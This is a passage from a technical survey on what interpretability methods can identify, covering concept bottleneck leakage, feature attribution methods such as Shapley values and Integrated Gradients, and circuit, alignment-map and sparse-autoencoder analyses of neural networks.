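*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces leakage to the training objective. Let z be a unit's activation, c its annotated concept and x the input. Training on annotations increases the mutual information I(z; c), so z comes to contain all the information about c. Nothing limits what else z contains, and in the worst case it could encode all of x and still predict c perfectly. Extra information doesn't harm the prediction if the read-out ignores it, but here training encourages the inference layer to use it.

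Their remedy is to require I(z; x | c) = 0, so that once the concept is known, the input gives no further information about the activation. In training, a second small network predicts z from c, and a penalty on the squared difference pulls z towards that prediction. For a yes-or-no concept, the prediction is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The activations of 0.91 and 0.99 correspond to logits of 2.3 and 4.6, so the penalty would pull both towards 3. Training also adds random noise to z, which obscures any small remaining difference.

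If a model meets the requirement exactly, the activation depends only on the concept and on noise. The annotations are the same as before, so the activation is identifiable because of the added requirement. In practice, training trades off the penalty against the label loss. When the concepts don't determine the label, leaking still improves predictions, and the outcome depends on the penalty's weight.

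The remedy also determines which number to enter when a person corrects a concept. A sigmoid reaches 1 only at an infinite logit, so people usually enter the 95th percentile of the unit's activations for "present" and the 5th for "absent". In the example with sparrows and gulls, the 95th percentile is the gulls' value, so confirming that a sparrow has wings would make the model classify it as a gull.

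A blunter remedy is to pass on only zeros and ones. This removes the difference between 0.91 and 0.99 but usually reduces accuracy. Mahinpei and colleagues warn that it may not be enough, because even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can capture a surprising amount about the data.

### Training on shuffled annotations

If a model's predictions depend on what its concepts mean, they should fail when the annotations are meaningless. Park (2026) tested this in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* by giving each training image the concept labels of another image and retraining the models. This shuffling preserves how common each concept is and which concepts occur together, but removes any connection between the labels and the image or its class.

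The main test used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with 892 concepts that an image-and-text model had labelled. Guessing gives 1% accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy after shuffling |
|---|---|
| Yes-or-no concepts, treated as independent | 1.0% |
| Yes-or-no concepts with dependencies (Park's model) | 1.0% |
| Stochastic model with correlated logits | 5.0% |
| Label-free model with continuous activations | 65.3% |

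The label-free model had scored 64.8% with the correct concept labels, so its accuracy did not depend on what the labels meant. Its inference layer takes as input hundreds of continuous activations from a pretrained image network, which are much like the random concepts of Mahinpei and colleagues. Park had to switch off the model's filter, which would have rejected every shuffled concept, so a normal user would have noticed the problem.

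The shuffled-label test shows what a design can pass through its bottleneck, but a model trained on correct labels might leak less. Park therefore also replaced all the predicted concepts in models trained on correct labels with the true ones, which should help a model that uses the concepts as intended. This sharply lowered the accuracy of the label-free model and raised that of the other three. In a related experiment on ten classes of photographs, correcting 50 of the 143 concepts in random order reduced the label-free model's accuracy from 86.7% to 77.8%, while the model with independent yes-or-no concepts improved from 86.8% to 89.3%.

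### When leaked information helps

Most of this research treats leakage as a defect. Espinosa Zarlenga's *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) objects that real sets of concepts are almost always incomplete. If nobody annotated "scales", a model restricted to the annotated concepts may be unable to recognise reptiles. To be accurate, the model must somehow pass the missing information about the label to its inference layer.

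Espinosa Zarlenga tested this on the bird photographs with only 22 of the 112 attributes. One model was trained independently and leaked very little. The other, a hybrid, had 500 units without annotations alongside the 22 concept units. Their concept predictions were about equally good (average AUC of 0.937 for the hybrid and 0.939 for the independent model), but the hybrid classified 73.3% of the birds correctly, compared with 47.6% for the independent model. Replacing predicted concepts with true ones also raised the hybrid's accuracy. After several corrections, it was more accurate than the independent model with all 22 concepts corrected.

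This result holds only if the edit leaves the leaked information in place. In the hybrid, correcting "has wings" changes one concept unit and none of the extra units. Concept embedding models also keep the leaked information. For each concept, they compute two vectors from the image, one for "present" and one for "absent". An edit switches from one vector to the other, and both contain further information about the image. If the leaked information is in the concept's own activation, as with the sparrows and gulls, an edit erases it. On a set of animal photographs, with 9 of 85 concepts, jointly trained models that leak in this way were more accurate than independent ones at first but got worse as the researcher corrected their concepts.

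The inference layer must also learn to use the concept units. Without special training, the large hybrid hardly responded to edits, presumably because its inference layer could get what it needed from the extra units. Espinosa Zarlenga added a term to the loss that measures the label error when all the concepts have their true values. If C is the true concepts, R the extra information and Y the label, the lowest this term can be is

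H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C).

The data fix the first term on the right, so reducing the loss means filling R with information about the label that the concepts lack. The proof assumes that an edit changes only the part of the representation that holds the concept, but does not show that training will separate that part from the rest. Espinosa Zarlenga's explanation is that networks tend to learn simple solutions, and that using the correct concept values already supplied is simpler than encoding them again elsewhere.

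The added term made the hybrid respond to edits on the bird data and four other tasks. For one of these, which had 717 classes and only about 20 images per class, Espinosa Zarlenga also switched off 75% of the extra units at random during training to stop the model from memorising images through them. When the bird models had all 112 attributes, every leaky model responded to edits even without the added term, though some only slightly.

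The inference layer's concept weights also seemed sensible. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga listed the five units with the largest weights. The hybrid and the independent model shared 4.31 of the five on average, close to the 4.45 shared by two independent models trained from different random seeds. Without the added term, the hybrid shared only 2.01 with the independent model.

These experiments refute the claim that leakage always makes a model unresponsive to correction. They don't show what the 500 extra units mean, so a person who reads the 22 concepts sees only part of the basis for a prediction. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either when concepts are missing. But if a model passes on only yes-or-no concepts, those concepts fully account for its output, even when the output is wrong. The hybrid lacks this property but is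 about 26 percentage points more accurate.

The dispute is partly about definitions. Espinosa Zarlenga counts the extra units as a form of leakage, while Kalampalikis and colleagues exempt such side channels from their measure because a designer adds them openly. Almudévar and colleagues' argument concerns hidden information in the concept units themselves, and a hybrid could in principle keep those units free of it. Espinosa Zarlenga also leaves open the objection that leaked information may come from accidental patterns in the training data. A model that relies on such patterns can fail in new conditions, and earlier work that Espinosa Zarlenga cites found that corrections may then stop helping too.

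## What feature attributions determine

Developers have to build a concept bottleneck into a network before they train it. For other networks, people often explain a prediction through its inputs, whose meanings they already know. A feature attribution gives each input feature a score for how much it contributed to the output. For a model that assesses loan applications, the scores might be +20 for income and −5 for existing debt.

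Anyone who has the model can compute its output for any input, so the open question is how much one can learn about the model from the scores. In the general test for identifiability, the hypotheses here are models, the evidence is the list of scores, and the property is the answer to a user's question, such as whether a higher income would help the applicant.

### Two ways to compute the scores

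Two of the most common methods compare the input x with a baseline x′, which represents the absence of the features.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the features are the players. We start from the baseline, switch the features one at a time to their values in x, and record how much each switch changes the output. A feature's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. If v(S) is the output when only the features in the set S have been switched, and there are d features, the value for feature i is

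φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum covers every set S that leaves out i. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. Lundberg and Lee brought this method to machine learning under the name SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). SHAP usually averages over many baselines taken from the training data.

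Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced the other method, Integrated Gradients, in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. It moves all the features together along a straight line from x′ to x and adds up each feature's effect on the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + t(x − x′)) dt.

The gradient at the input x alone can miss an important feature. "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 its gradient is 0, although the output is 1 higher than at the baseline x′ = 0. Integrated Gradients gives the feature a score of 1.

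Both methods depend only on the function a network computes. If the two skull networks gave the same output for every input, they would get the same attributions, so we can't determine from them how a network works inside.

### Unique methods with different answers

Researchers justify both methods with axioms, which are properties that scores ought to have. One axiom, completeness, requires the scores to add up to f(x) − f(x′). Another, dummy, requires a score of 0 for any feature that never affects the output. If there are enough axioms, there may be only one method that satisfies them all.

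Lundberg and Lee claimed that completeness and two other axioms, missingness and consistency, single out Shapley values. Missingness gives a score of 0 to features that are absent from the input. Consistency means that a feature's score cannot fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every context. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (van Batenburg, 2025) gives a counterexample and proves that the theorem also needs symmetry, which requires equal scores for features that contribute equally in every context. For example, a method that always switches the features in the same order satisfies the three original axioms, but for f = x₁x₂ at (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), it gives all the credit to whichever feature comes second.

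The original uniqueness claim for Integrated Gradients also has counterexamples. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) repaired it in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, using several sets of axioms. They prove, for example, that among methods that add up gradients along a single path on which no feature reverses direction, only Integrated Gradients both treats symmetric features equally and is unaffected by a change of units.

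Even a correct uniqueness theorem does not show that the scores measure what a user wants to know. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f = min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0, because x₁ is the smaller number along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values give ½ to each, because the output rises only after both features have been switched from their baseline values to their input values, and each feature is switched last in half of the orders. The paper calls the choice between these results "somewhat subjective".

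The choice is easier once we have a specific question. If we want to know whether a small reduction in x₂ would matter, 0 is a good score, since x₂ could fall from 3 to 1 without changing the output. If we want to know the effect of setting x₂ to 0, a good score is 1, since the output would drop by 1, but neither method gives x₂ that score. *Feature Importance* (2023), a critique of the Shapley axioms, argues that a Shapley value of 7.2, for example, has no clear interpretation. Users simply treat features with larger values as more important.

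### The choice of baseline

Integrated Gradients can give very different scores for the same model and input if we change the baseline. For example, the function f = x₁x₂ outputs 1 at the input (1, 1), and its derivatives with respect to x₁ and x₂ are x₂ and x₁, respectively.

With a baseline of (0, 0), both features equal t along the line, so each score is the integral of t from 0 to 1, which is 0.5. With a baseline of (1, 0), x₁ doesn't change, so its score is 0. The derivative with respect to x₂ is 1 all along the line, so x₂ gets a score of 1. Two more baselines give other results:

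| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Score for x₁ | Score for x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline where the output is close to zero, but all four baselines meet that condition. With the last baseline, x₁ gets a negative score because it is lower in the input than in the baseline, even though raising it from its input value would increase the output.

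A common baseline for images is a black picture. Every black pixel in the input then gets a score of 0, because xᵢ − xᵢ′ is 0, even if the network relies on that part of the picture being dark.

In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that every attribution method relies on some choice of this kind. They report that Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

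### Behaviour outside the data

Attributions can also depend on a model's outputs on inputs that never occur. Suppose two sensors always give the same reading, so x₁ = x₂ in every example. The models f = x₁ and f = x₂ then make the same predictions on all the data. With an input of (1, 1) and a baseline of (0, 0), the first model's attributions are 1 and 0, and the second model's are 0 and 1.

The model f = x₁ + c(x₁ − x₂) makes the same predictions on the data for every number c, but its scores are 1 + c and −c. If c is 99, the scores are 100 and −99. The predictions on the data determine only the sum of the scores.

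The baseline, the input and every point on the line between them have x₁ = x₂, so Integrated Gradients never evaluates the model at an unrealistic input. The ambiguity comes from the partial derivatives, which measure how the output would change if one sensor's reading changed and the other's stayed the same. Each set of scores correctly describes its own model, but a researcher who trained one of these models couldn't use its scores as evidence that one sensor is more informative than the other.

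Conditional Shapley values avoid this dependence. They define v(S) as the model's average output over the examples that share the input's values for the features in S. Anyone who knows x₁ also knows x₂, so if the average reading is 0, both sensors get a score of ½ under every one of these models. Conditional Shapley values depend only on predictions for realistic inputs, so the predictions on the data determine them. However, x₂ gets half the credit even in the model f = x₁, which ignores it. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) describes the conditional version as "true to the data" and the usual, marginal version as "true to the model".

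Giving credit to an ignored feature is consistent with the dummy axiom, though it may seem to violate it. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) explains that game theorists define the axiom in terms of v(S), and x₂ affects v(S) here because it provides information about x₁. But a user who takes x₂'s non-zero score to mean that the model uses x₂ will be wrong.

Conditional scores also depend on which features we list. Let f = x₁ + x₃, where x₃ is independent of the sensors and also averages 0, and let all three features equal 1. The conditional scores are ½, ½ and 1, so x₃ appears to matter twice as much as x₁. If we leave the duplicate sensor x₂ off the list, x₁ and x₃ both score 1. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that there is no obvious rule for whether to count related features separately. Conditional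 scores are also hard to estimate, and *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) finds them highly sensitive to sparse data.

### Interventions in unobserved directions

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives a proof that extends the sensor example to interventions on language models. In its setup, a researcher records a model's internal activations and outputs for a set of prompts and wants to predict how shifting the activations in a chosen direction u would change the output.

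Let F be the function from activations to outputs, and suppose the recorded activations differ from each other only along directions in a subspace V. Choose a vector ζ perpendicular to V and any recorded activation h₁, and replace F(h) with

F(h) + ζ · (h − h₁).

The added term is 0 at every recorded activation, so the records stay the same. But the predicted effect of a small push u changes by u · ζ. If u lies outside V, some choice of ζ makes this change any given number, so the records determine neither the size nor the sign of the effect. In the sensor example, V is the direction in which both readings change together, ζ is (c, −c), and raising x₁ alone by 1 has a predicted effect of 1 + c.

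The proof assumes that the possible functions include F plus any such linear term, and that the researcher has only the records. Someone who has the network can compute its gradient and find the effect of a small push directly.

Guo and colleagues tested this on features found by sparse autoencoders, networks that express activations as combinations of a few learned directions. They analysed prompts in groups of at most eleven, which limited V to ten dimensions, and the typical intervention pointed almost entirely outside it. When switching off a single feature changed the output, the gradient had correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91–97% of cases, compared with 17–35% for a linear probe fitted to the recorded activations and outputs. The probe did worse partly because it used only the last position in the text, so it predicted no change for features that were never active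 there.

### An impossibility theorem

Even when we have the model, a list of scores is only a summary of it. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied what a user can infer from the scores alone about how the output responds when one feature moves slightly. The theorem has four premises:

1. The method is complete. Its scores add up to the difference between the output at x and the average output over the baselines.
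2. The method is linear. If the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's score is the one it would get if its own function were the whole model.
3. The class of possible models is rich enough. It includes models that behave in either of the two ways the user wants to distinguish near x, and that consist of straight pieces elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks with ReLU units can represent such functions.
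4. The feature can take a continuous range of values, and at least some of the baseline values lie outside the range the user is asking about.

Integrated Gradients satisfies the first two premises under mild conditions on the model, and so does the usual marginal version of SHAP. Under the theorem's premises, no rule based on the scores can reliably distinguish the two behaviours. Suppose a rule correctly identifies the first behaviour with probability at least p in every model that has it, and the second with probability at least q. Then p + q is at most 1, which is no better than random guessing.

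Two loan models illustrate the proof. Each adds a function of income to functions of the other features. An applicant earns 50,000, and the baseline income is 0.

- In the first model, income contributes 0 points at the baseline and 20 points at 50,000. Between 45,000 and 55,000, each extra thousand adds a point.
- In the second model, income also contributes 0 points at the baseline and 20 at 50,000. But between 45,000 and 55,000, each extra thousand removes a point.

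Straight lines connect the baseline to the range around 50,000. Linearity lets us look at income's contribution on its own, and by completeness its score must then be 20 − 0 = 20 in both models, whichever complete and linear method we use. If the applicant's income rose to 55,000, the total would go up by 5 in the first model and down by 5 in the second, so the applicant can't tell from the score which would happen.

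Income's score can also change when the model's behaviour near the applicant's income does not. If we change the contribution at the baseline from 0 to 30, the score becomes −10, although the model behaves the same for incomes between 45,000 and 55,000. Completeness makes the score depend on the model's behaviour far from the applicant's income.

The theorem's axioms are compatible and both methods satisfy them, so Sarpong and Commey aren't quite right to describe it as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. But satisfying the axioms doesn't help with questions about small changes. In these two models, the score of 20 does correctly give the number of points the applicant would lose if their income were 0. That interpretation fails when features interact. In the example f = x₁x₂, setting x₁ to 0 would reduce the output by 1, but x₁'s score from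 the baseline (0, 0) is only 0.5.

### Tasks covered by the theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to two common uses of attributions. One is recourse, where a user wants to know whether to raise or lower a feature to get a better result. The other is finding spurious features, for example by checking whether a watermark on an x-ray affects a diagnosis.

The gradient at x can reliably show whether the output is sensitive to sufficiently small changes in a feature, because it depends only on the model's behaviour near x. Complete and linear methods can't guarantee this, whatever the size of the change, if the baseline has values outside the range in question.

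They also cite a study of clinical trials in which Liu and colleagues took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the trial's hazard ratio. The theorem doesn't directly cover this case if each criterion is either applied or not, but the inference can still fail. If a criterion raises the ratio by 1 when applied alone and lowers it by 1 when added to a second criterion, its Shapley value is ½(1 − 1) = 0.

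The theorem is about the worst case, so it doesn't show how often attributions mislead people in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues also calculated an average for a family of simple curves, such as f(x) = ax² − x, where a has a standard normal distribution. If the baseline values average 0 and their squares average between ½ and 1, the score at x = 1 is positive only when a is above a threshold greater than 2. The slope there is positive whenever a is above ½. The score and the slope therefore have opposite signs for between 29% and 31% of these curves.

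### Experiments on eight datasets

Models trained on real data might behave better than the theorem's worst case. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tabular data and three of small images. For 20 test examples per dataset, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in each direction and recorded the output. They then checked whether the sign and size of the attribution scores predicted the better direction for recourse, and whether the size predicted which features the output was sensitive to.

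SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. On some of the tables, three simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the example did much better: the gradient, an average of nearby gradients called SmoothGrad, and LIME, which fits a linear model to nearby points. On the images, every method was close to guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the networks trained on tables were simpler, so the gradient remained a good guide over a wider range.

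The results show that the theorem's worst case isn't confined to contrived models, at least for these two tasks. But the image tests were particularly demanding, because each feature was a single pixel and the researchers had to approximate SHAP by hiding groups of pixels. The results therefore don't show that attributions fail to locate larger regions that matter.

### Querying the model

Bilodeau and colleagues instead propose defining the question precisely and then querying the model. A single query answers the loan applicant's question, with the income set to 55,000 and everything else unchanged.

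Checking a whole range of values takes more queries and a limit on how fast the output can change. Suppose the output changes by at most 1 for each unit of a feature, and we want to detect any change of 0.01 or more as the feature increases by up to 0.05. If the output differs from its original value by 0.01 at some point in this range, it can't return to that value within a distance of less than 0.01. At least a fifth of the range therefore shows some change, so each random query has at least a 20% chance of finding it. Eleven queries find it with probability at least 1 − 0.8¹¹, or about 91%. If the feature has no effect, every query returns the original output, so there are no false positives.

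The same limit on the rate of change doesn't help complete and linear methods, because the theorem's counterexamples can satisfy it too. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 queries would detect more than 90% of such effects without false alarms. They also show that no method can do much better in the worst case, although a faster method might work for models with more structure.

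### Attribution maps that data can identify

The methods so far explain a particular model. In *Time-series attribution maps with regularized contrastive learning*, Schneider, González Laiz and colleagues (2025) instead asked which latent variables affect which observed variables. For example, the observations might be the activity of many neurons over time, and the latent variables might include an animal's position. In the notation of causal representation learning, the observations are x = g(z), and the attribution map is the matrix J_g of derivatives of x with respect to z. A zero for a given pair of latent and observed variables means that the latent variable doesn't affect the observed one.

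Their theorem assumes that no two values of z produce the same observation. The latent variables form independent groups and change over time according to a distribution of a suitable form, such as small random steps within a box. For all groups but one, there must also be a recorded label that tracks the group, such as the animal's measured position. With unlimited data and perfect training, the argument has five steps:

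1. The researchers train an encoder to distinguish pairs of moments that are close in time, or have similar labels, from random pairs. The best encoder outputs Bz, where the matrix B can mix latent variables within a group but not between groups.
2. If J_f is the matrix of the encoder's derivatives, differentiating f(g(z)) = Bz gives J_f J_g = B.
3. This equation doesn't determine J_f. There are usually more observed variables than latent ones, so the encoder can respond in any way to changes that never occur in the data.
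4. A penalty on the size of J_f selects the smallest matrix that satisfies the equation. Its pseudo-inverse is J_g B⁻¹.
5. B⁻¹ doesn't mix groups either. If a group has no effect on an observed variable, the corresponding entries are therefore zero, and otherwise at least one of them is not.

The two-sensor example shows why the penalty matters. Suppose a single latent variable z, the temperature, produces both readings, so x₁ = x₂ = z. The encoder f = x₁ recovers the temperature exactly, but its derivatives are (1, 0), and their pseudo-inverse wrongly implies that temperature affects only the first sensor. The smallest derivatives an encoder can have while still recovering the temperature are (½, ½). Their pseudo-inverse has two entries of 1, which correctly implies that temperature affects both sensors.

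If the other assumptions hold, the smallest encoder gives the correct pattern of zeros whatever g is, so the penalty isn't an assumption chosen just to pick one answer. The theorem doesn't determine how strongly each latent variable acts, because B is unknown. It also doesn't determine which variables within a group are responsible.

Some of the assumptions can be checked. Schneider and colleagues prove that, given enough data, the training loss can't fall below the level reached by guessing if a label is unrelated to the latent variables. A user who recorded an irrelevant label would see that training made no progress.

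Schneider and colleagues tested the method on ten simulated datasets, each with 100,000 time points and 50 simulated neurons. One group of latent variables affected all the neurons, and the other only half. They report that the method reliably distinguished real links from absent ones and significantly outperformed earlier methods based on Shapley values, gradients or removing features. The simulated latent variables moved in small random steps within a box, as the theorem requires, so these tests show that ordinary training can get close enough to the optimum for the theorem to be useful. For recordings from a real brain, the result also depends on whether the latent variables move in the assumed way.

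## Circuits, algorithms and sparse features inside a network

Shapley values and Integrated Gradients can't distinguish between two networks with the same outputs. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find the algorithm a network carries out by also recording its internal activations, changing them and observing the effect on the output. This additional evidence rules out some explanations that fit the outputs, but often leaves many others.

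A mechanistic explanation consists of an algorithm and an account of where in the network each step happens. Some researchers begin with the location. They look for a circuit, a set of neurons and connections that gives the same outputs as the whole network when everything else is removed. They then interpret each neuron in the circuit, for example as a logic gate. An interpretation is consistent if each neuron's interpreted value follows from the interpreted values of the neurons that feed into it.

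Other researchers begin with an algorithm and look for its variables inside the network. They test a proposed location with interchange interventions, which copy the activations there from a run on one input into a run on another. They then make the corresponding swap in the algorithm and check whether the two outputs match. The share of swaps that match is the interchange intervention accuracy. If every swap matches, the algorithm is causally aligned with the network.

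### Two interpretations of one small network

XOR is a function that returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs, a and b, is 1. The following network computes it with two hidden neurons:

h₁ = a + b, h₂ = max(0, a + b − ½), output = 3h₁ − 4h₂.

| Inputs | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One is 1 | 1 | ½ | 1 |
| Both 1 | 2 | 1½ | 0 |

We could interpret h₁ as OR, counting 1 and 2 as "on", and h₂ as AND, counting only 1½ as "on". The network then computes "OR but not AND", which is XOR. But we could also count h₁ as "on" only at 2, which makes it AND, and h₂ as "on" at both ½ and 1½, which makes it OR. The network still computes "OR but not AND", with the gates swapped. Both interpretations are consistent for every input.

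An interchange intervention distinguishes these interpretations. Suppose we run the network on (0, 0) but give h₁ the value 1, taken from a run on (1, 0). The output rises to 3, which we can count as 1 because it is above ½. If h₁ is OR, the swap turns OR on while AND stays off, so the algorithm also returns 1. If h₁ is AND, the swap should change nothing, because AND is off for both inputs. Only the interpretation of h₁ as OR predicts the result, and it also predicts the result of every other swap in this network.

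### Counting explanations

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. These had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. The true total is higher, because the search considered only logic gates implemented by single neurons.

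They also used interchange interventions to test two algorithms for XOR. Both achieved perfect accuracy, and there were 159 ways to place them in the network, not counting placements contained in larger ones. The interventions therefore determined neither the algorithm nor its location.

Some of these explanations differ very little, because two circuits count as different even if they differ only in one connection that hardly matters. A network may also do the same thing in two ways. If either of two neurons is enough to produce the right output, a circuit with only the first and a circuit with only the second are both perfect, and both describe something the network does. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls this overdetermination.

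Redundancy can't explain the hundreds of interpretations of a single circuit, because they assign different gates to the same neurons. But those interpretations passed only the consistency test, and many might fail an interchange intervention, as one did in the example above. The 159 placements are stronger evidence because they passed the stricter test.

Méloux and colleagues found that larger networks had more explanations. They trained networks with two hidden layers of k neurons to compute a single logic gate. As k rose from 2 to 5, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of aligned placements from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one aligned placement, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

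Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, probably because the network had less spare capacity. With k = 3, going from one gate to four reduced the number, but adding more gates did not change it significantly. Preferring simpler or sparser explanations still left more than one.

The researchers also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s. They searched only its last part, which has three layers of three neurons and one output, and found 3,209 circuits that worked on the activations this part receives. Joining any of these to the entire earlier part gives a circuit for the full network, so the full network has at least that many. Such a search is infeasible on a language model because there are far too many possible circuits.

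### Alignment maps that do the work themselves

Swapping whole neurons assumes that each variable in the algorithm has its own neurons. But a network may spread a variable over many neurons, as in the earlier classifier whose units held the sum and difference of size and brightness. Researchers often pass a layer's activations through an invertible function called an alignment map, swap some of the resulting coordinates, and convert the result back into activations. The usual method, distributed alignment search, learns a rotation that makes as many swaps as possible match the algorithm.

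*Causal Abstraction* (2023) presents the general theory behind this approach as a safeguard against "just-so" stories that have nothing to do with a model's internal workings. The theory doesn't require the alignment map to be linear, however. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if any invertible map is allowed, every algorithm for a task is causally aligned with every network that meets five conditions:

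1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as strings of text can.
2. Every layer has different activations for different inputs.
3. In every layer, each possible output results from some setting of the activations.
4. The network has enough neurons in enough layers to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

The second and third conditions roughly explain why. Since a layer's activations determine the input, the map can recover the input, compute the algorithm's variable from it, and store the result in its own coordinates. After a swap, the inverse map can return activations that make the rest of the network produce whatever output the algorithm requires. Because the map itself can compute the algorithm in this way, perfect accuracy is no evidence that the network does.

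The theorem shows that such a map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from data. Sutter and colleagues tested this using flexible invertible networks as alignment maps. One task was to predict the next name in sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. The proposed algorithm has a variable that records the order of the names. They looked for this variable in Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters.

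The flexible maps achieved 100% interchange intervention accuracy on models with random weights, which can't do the task. For the largest model, an eight-layer map was almost perfect at every stage of training, even though the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. Linear maps did well only once the model had learned the task.

In another experiment, a small network was given two pairs of vectors and had to decide whether both pairs were equal or both unequal, rather than one of each. With linear maps, accuracy fell sharply in the third layer, which suggested that the algorithm's variables were easier to find in the earlier layers. The difference between layers disappeared when the maps were flexible.

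Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify a preference for linear maps, though these results seem to favour them. Even a linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, so the map may have learned part of the task itself. The restriction to linear maps is an assumption about how networks store information, and interventions that rely on this assumption can't establish it.

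Testing the map on new kinds of input offers some protection. A map learned from one set of names had low accuracy on a different set. The earlier perfect scores came from tests on new sentences with familiar names.

### When a sparse code is unique

Researchers who don't have an algorithm in mind need a way to find the variables a network uses. Single neurons are often a poor choice because many respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of directions, called features, usually many more than the number of neurons in the layer. It describes each set of activations as a weighted sum of a few of these features. The list of weights, most of which are zero, is the sparse code. A popular version called TopK keeps only the k largest weights.

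Suppose first that we know the dictionary, and that it contains three directions in a plane:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (1, 1).

If only one feature is active at a time, the code is unique, because no two of the directions are parallel. But if two can be active, the point (2, 1) has two codes, 2d₁ + d₂ and d₁ + d₃, so we can't tell whether d₂ or d₃ was active.

A dictionary's spark is the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent. Codes with at most k active features are unique if the spark is greater than 2k. The same condition allowed sparse latent variables to be recovered from label-trained encoders. The spark here is 3, which is enough for k = 1 but not for k = 2. A layer with 768 neurons could have a dictionary with a spark of up to 769, so codes with as many as 384 active features could in principle be unique. Calculating the spark of a large dictionary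 is computationally intractable (NP-hard), as *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) points out, so researchers use conditions that are easier to check.

### Learning the dictionary too

In practice, the autoencoder has to learn the dictionary and the codes together. If two features are always active together, their activations fill a plane, and any other two independent directions in that plane would describe the data equally well. The features can be separated only if the data also include each one in other combinations. If two features are active at a time and the space has enough dimensions, each pair spans its own plane, and planes that share a feature intersect along that feature's direction.

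Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, adapt a theorem that makes this precise. For a dictionary of d features with at most k active, there is a set of

k × [d! / (k!(d − k)!)]²

codes that determines the dictionary up to the order and scale of its features. Any two dictionaries that satisfy the spark condition and reproduce the resulting activations exactly must then agree up to these changes. With 16 features and three active, the formula gives 940,800 codes. With 4,096 features and 40 active, a realistic size, it gives more than 10¹⁹⁰. Smaller sets may be enough in practice, but for real autoencoders this theorem guarantees nothing.

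Song and colleagues argue that TopK training makes the theorem's conditions more likely to hold, because it fixes the number of active features and reduces the reconstruction error. In simulations with 16 true features in eight dimensions, TopK autoencoders trained on only 50,000 examples recovered the true directions with an average cosine similarity of 0.97, where 1 means identical directions. Standard autoencoders, which only penalise large weights, reached 0.63. But the researchers had given the TopK models the true number of features and the number that were active.

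A dictionary can also be ambiguous because the network's response to a concept is random. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, give an example with two equally common activation patterns, u and v. In one model, concept c always produces u and concept d always produces v. In another, concept a occurs three-quarters of the time and produces u in two-thirds of those cases and v in the rest, while concept b always produces v. Both models predict the same data. If we saw v, we would be certain of d under the first model, but a and b would be equally likely under the second.

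Squires and Ravikumar prove a general theorem that the remaining ambiguity consists of the changes to the concepts that are consistent with both the assumed concept distributions and the assumed link between concepts and activations. In the earlier example of size and brightness, the normal distribution and linear mixing both allow rotations, so the data can't rule them out. They show that several known results, including ones on dictionary learning, follow from this theorem.

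### How far features agree between runs

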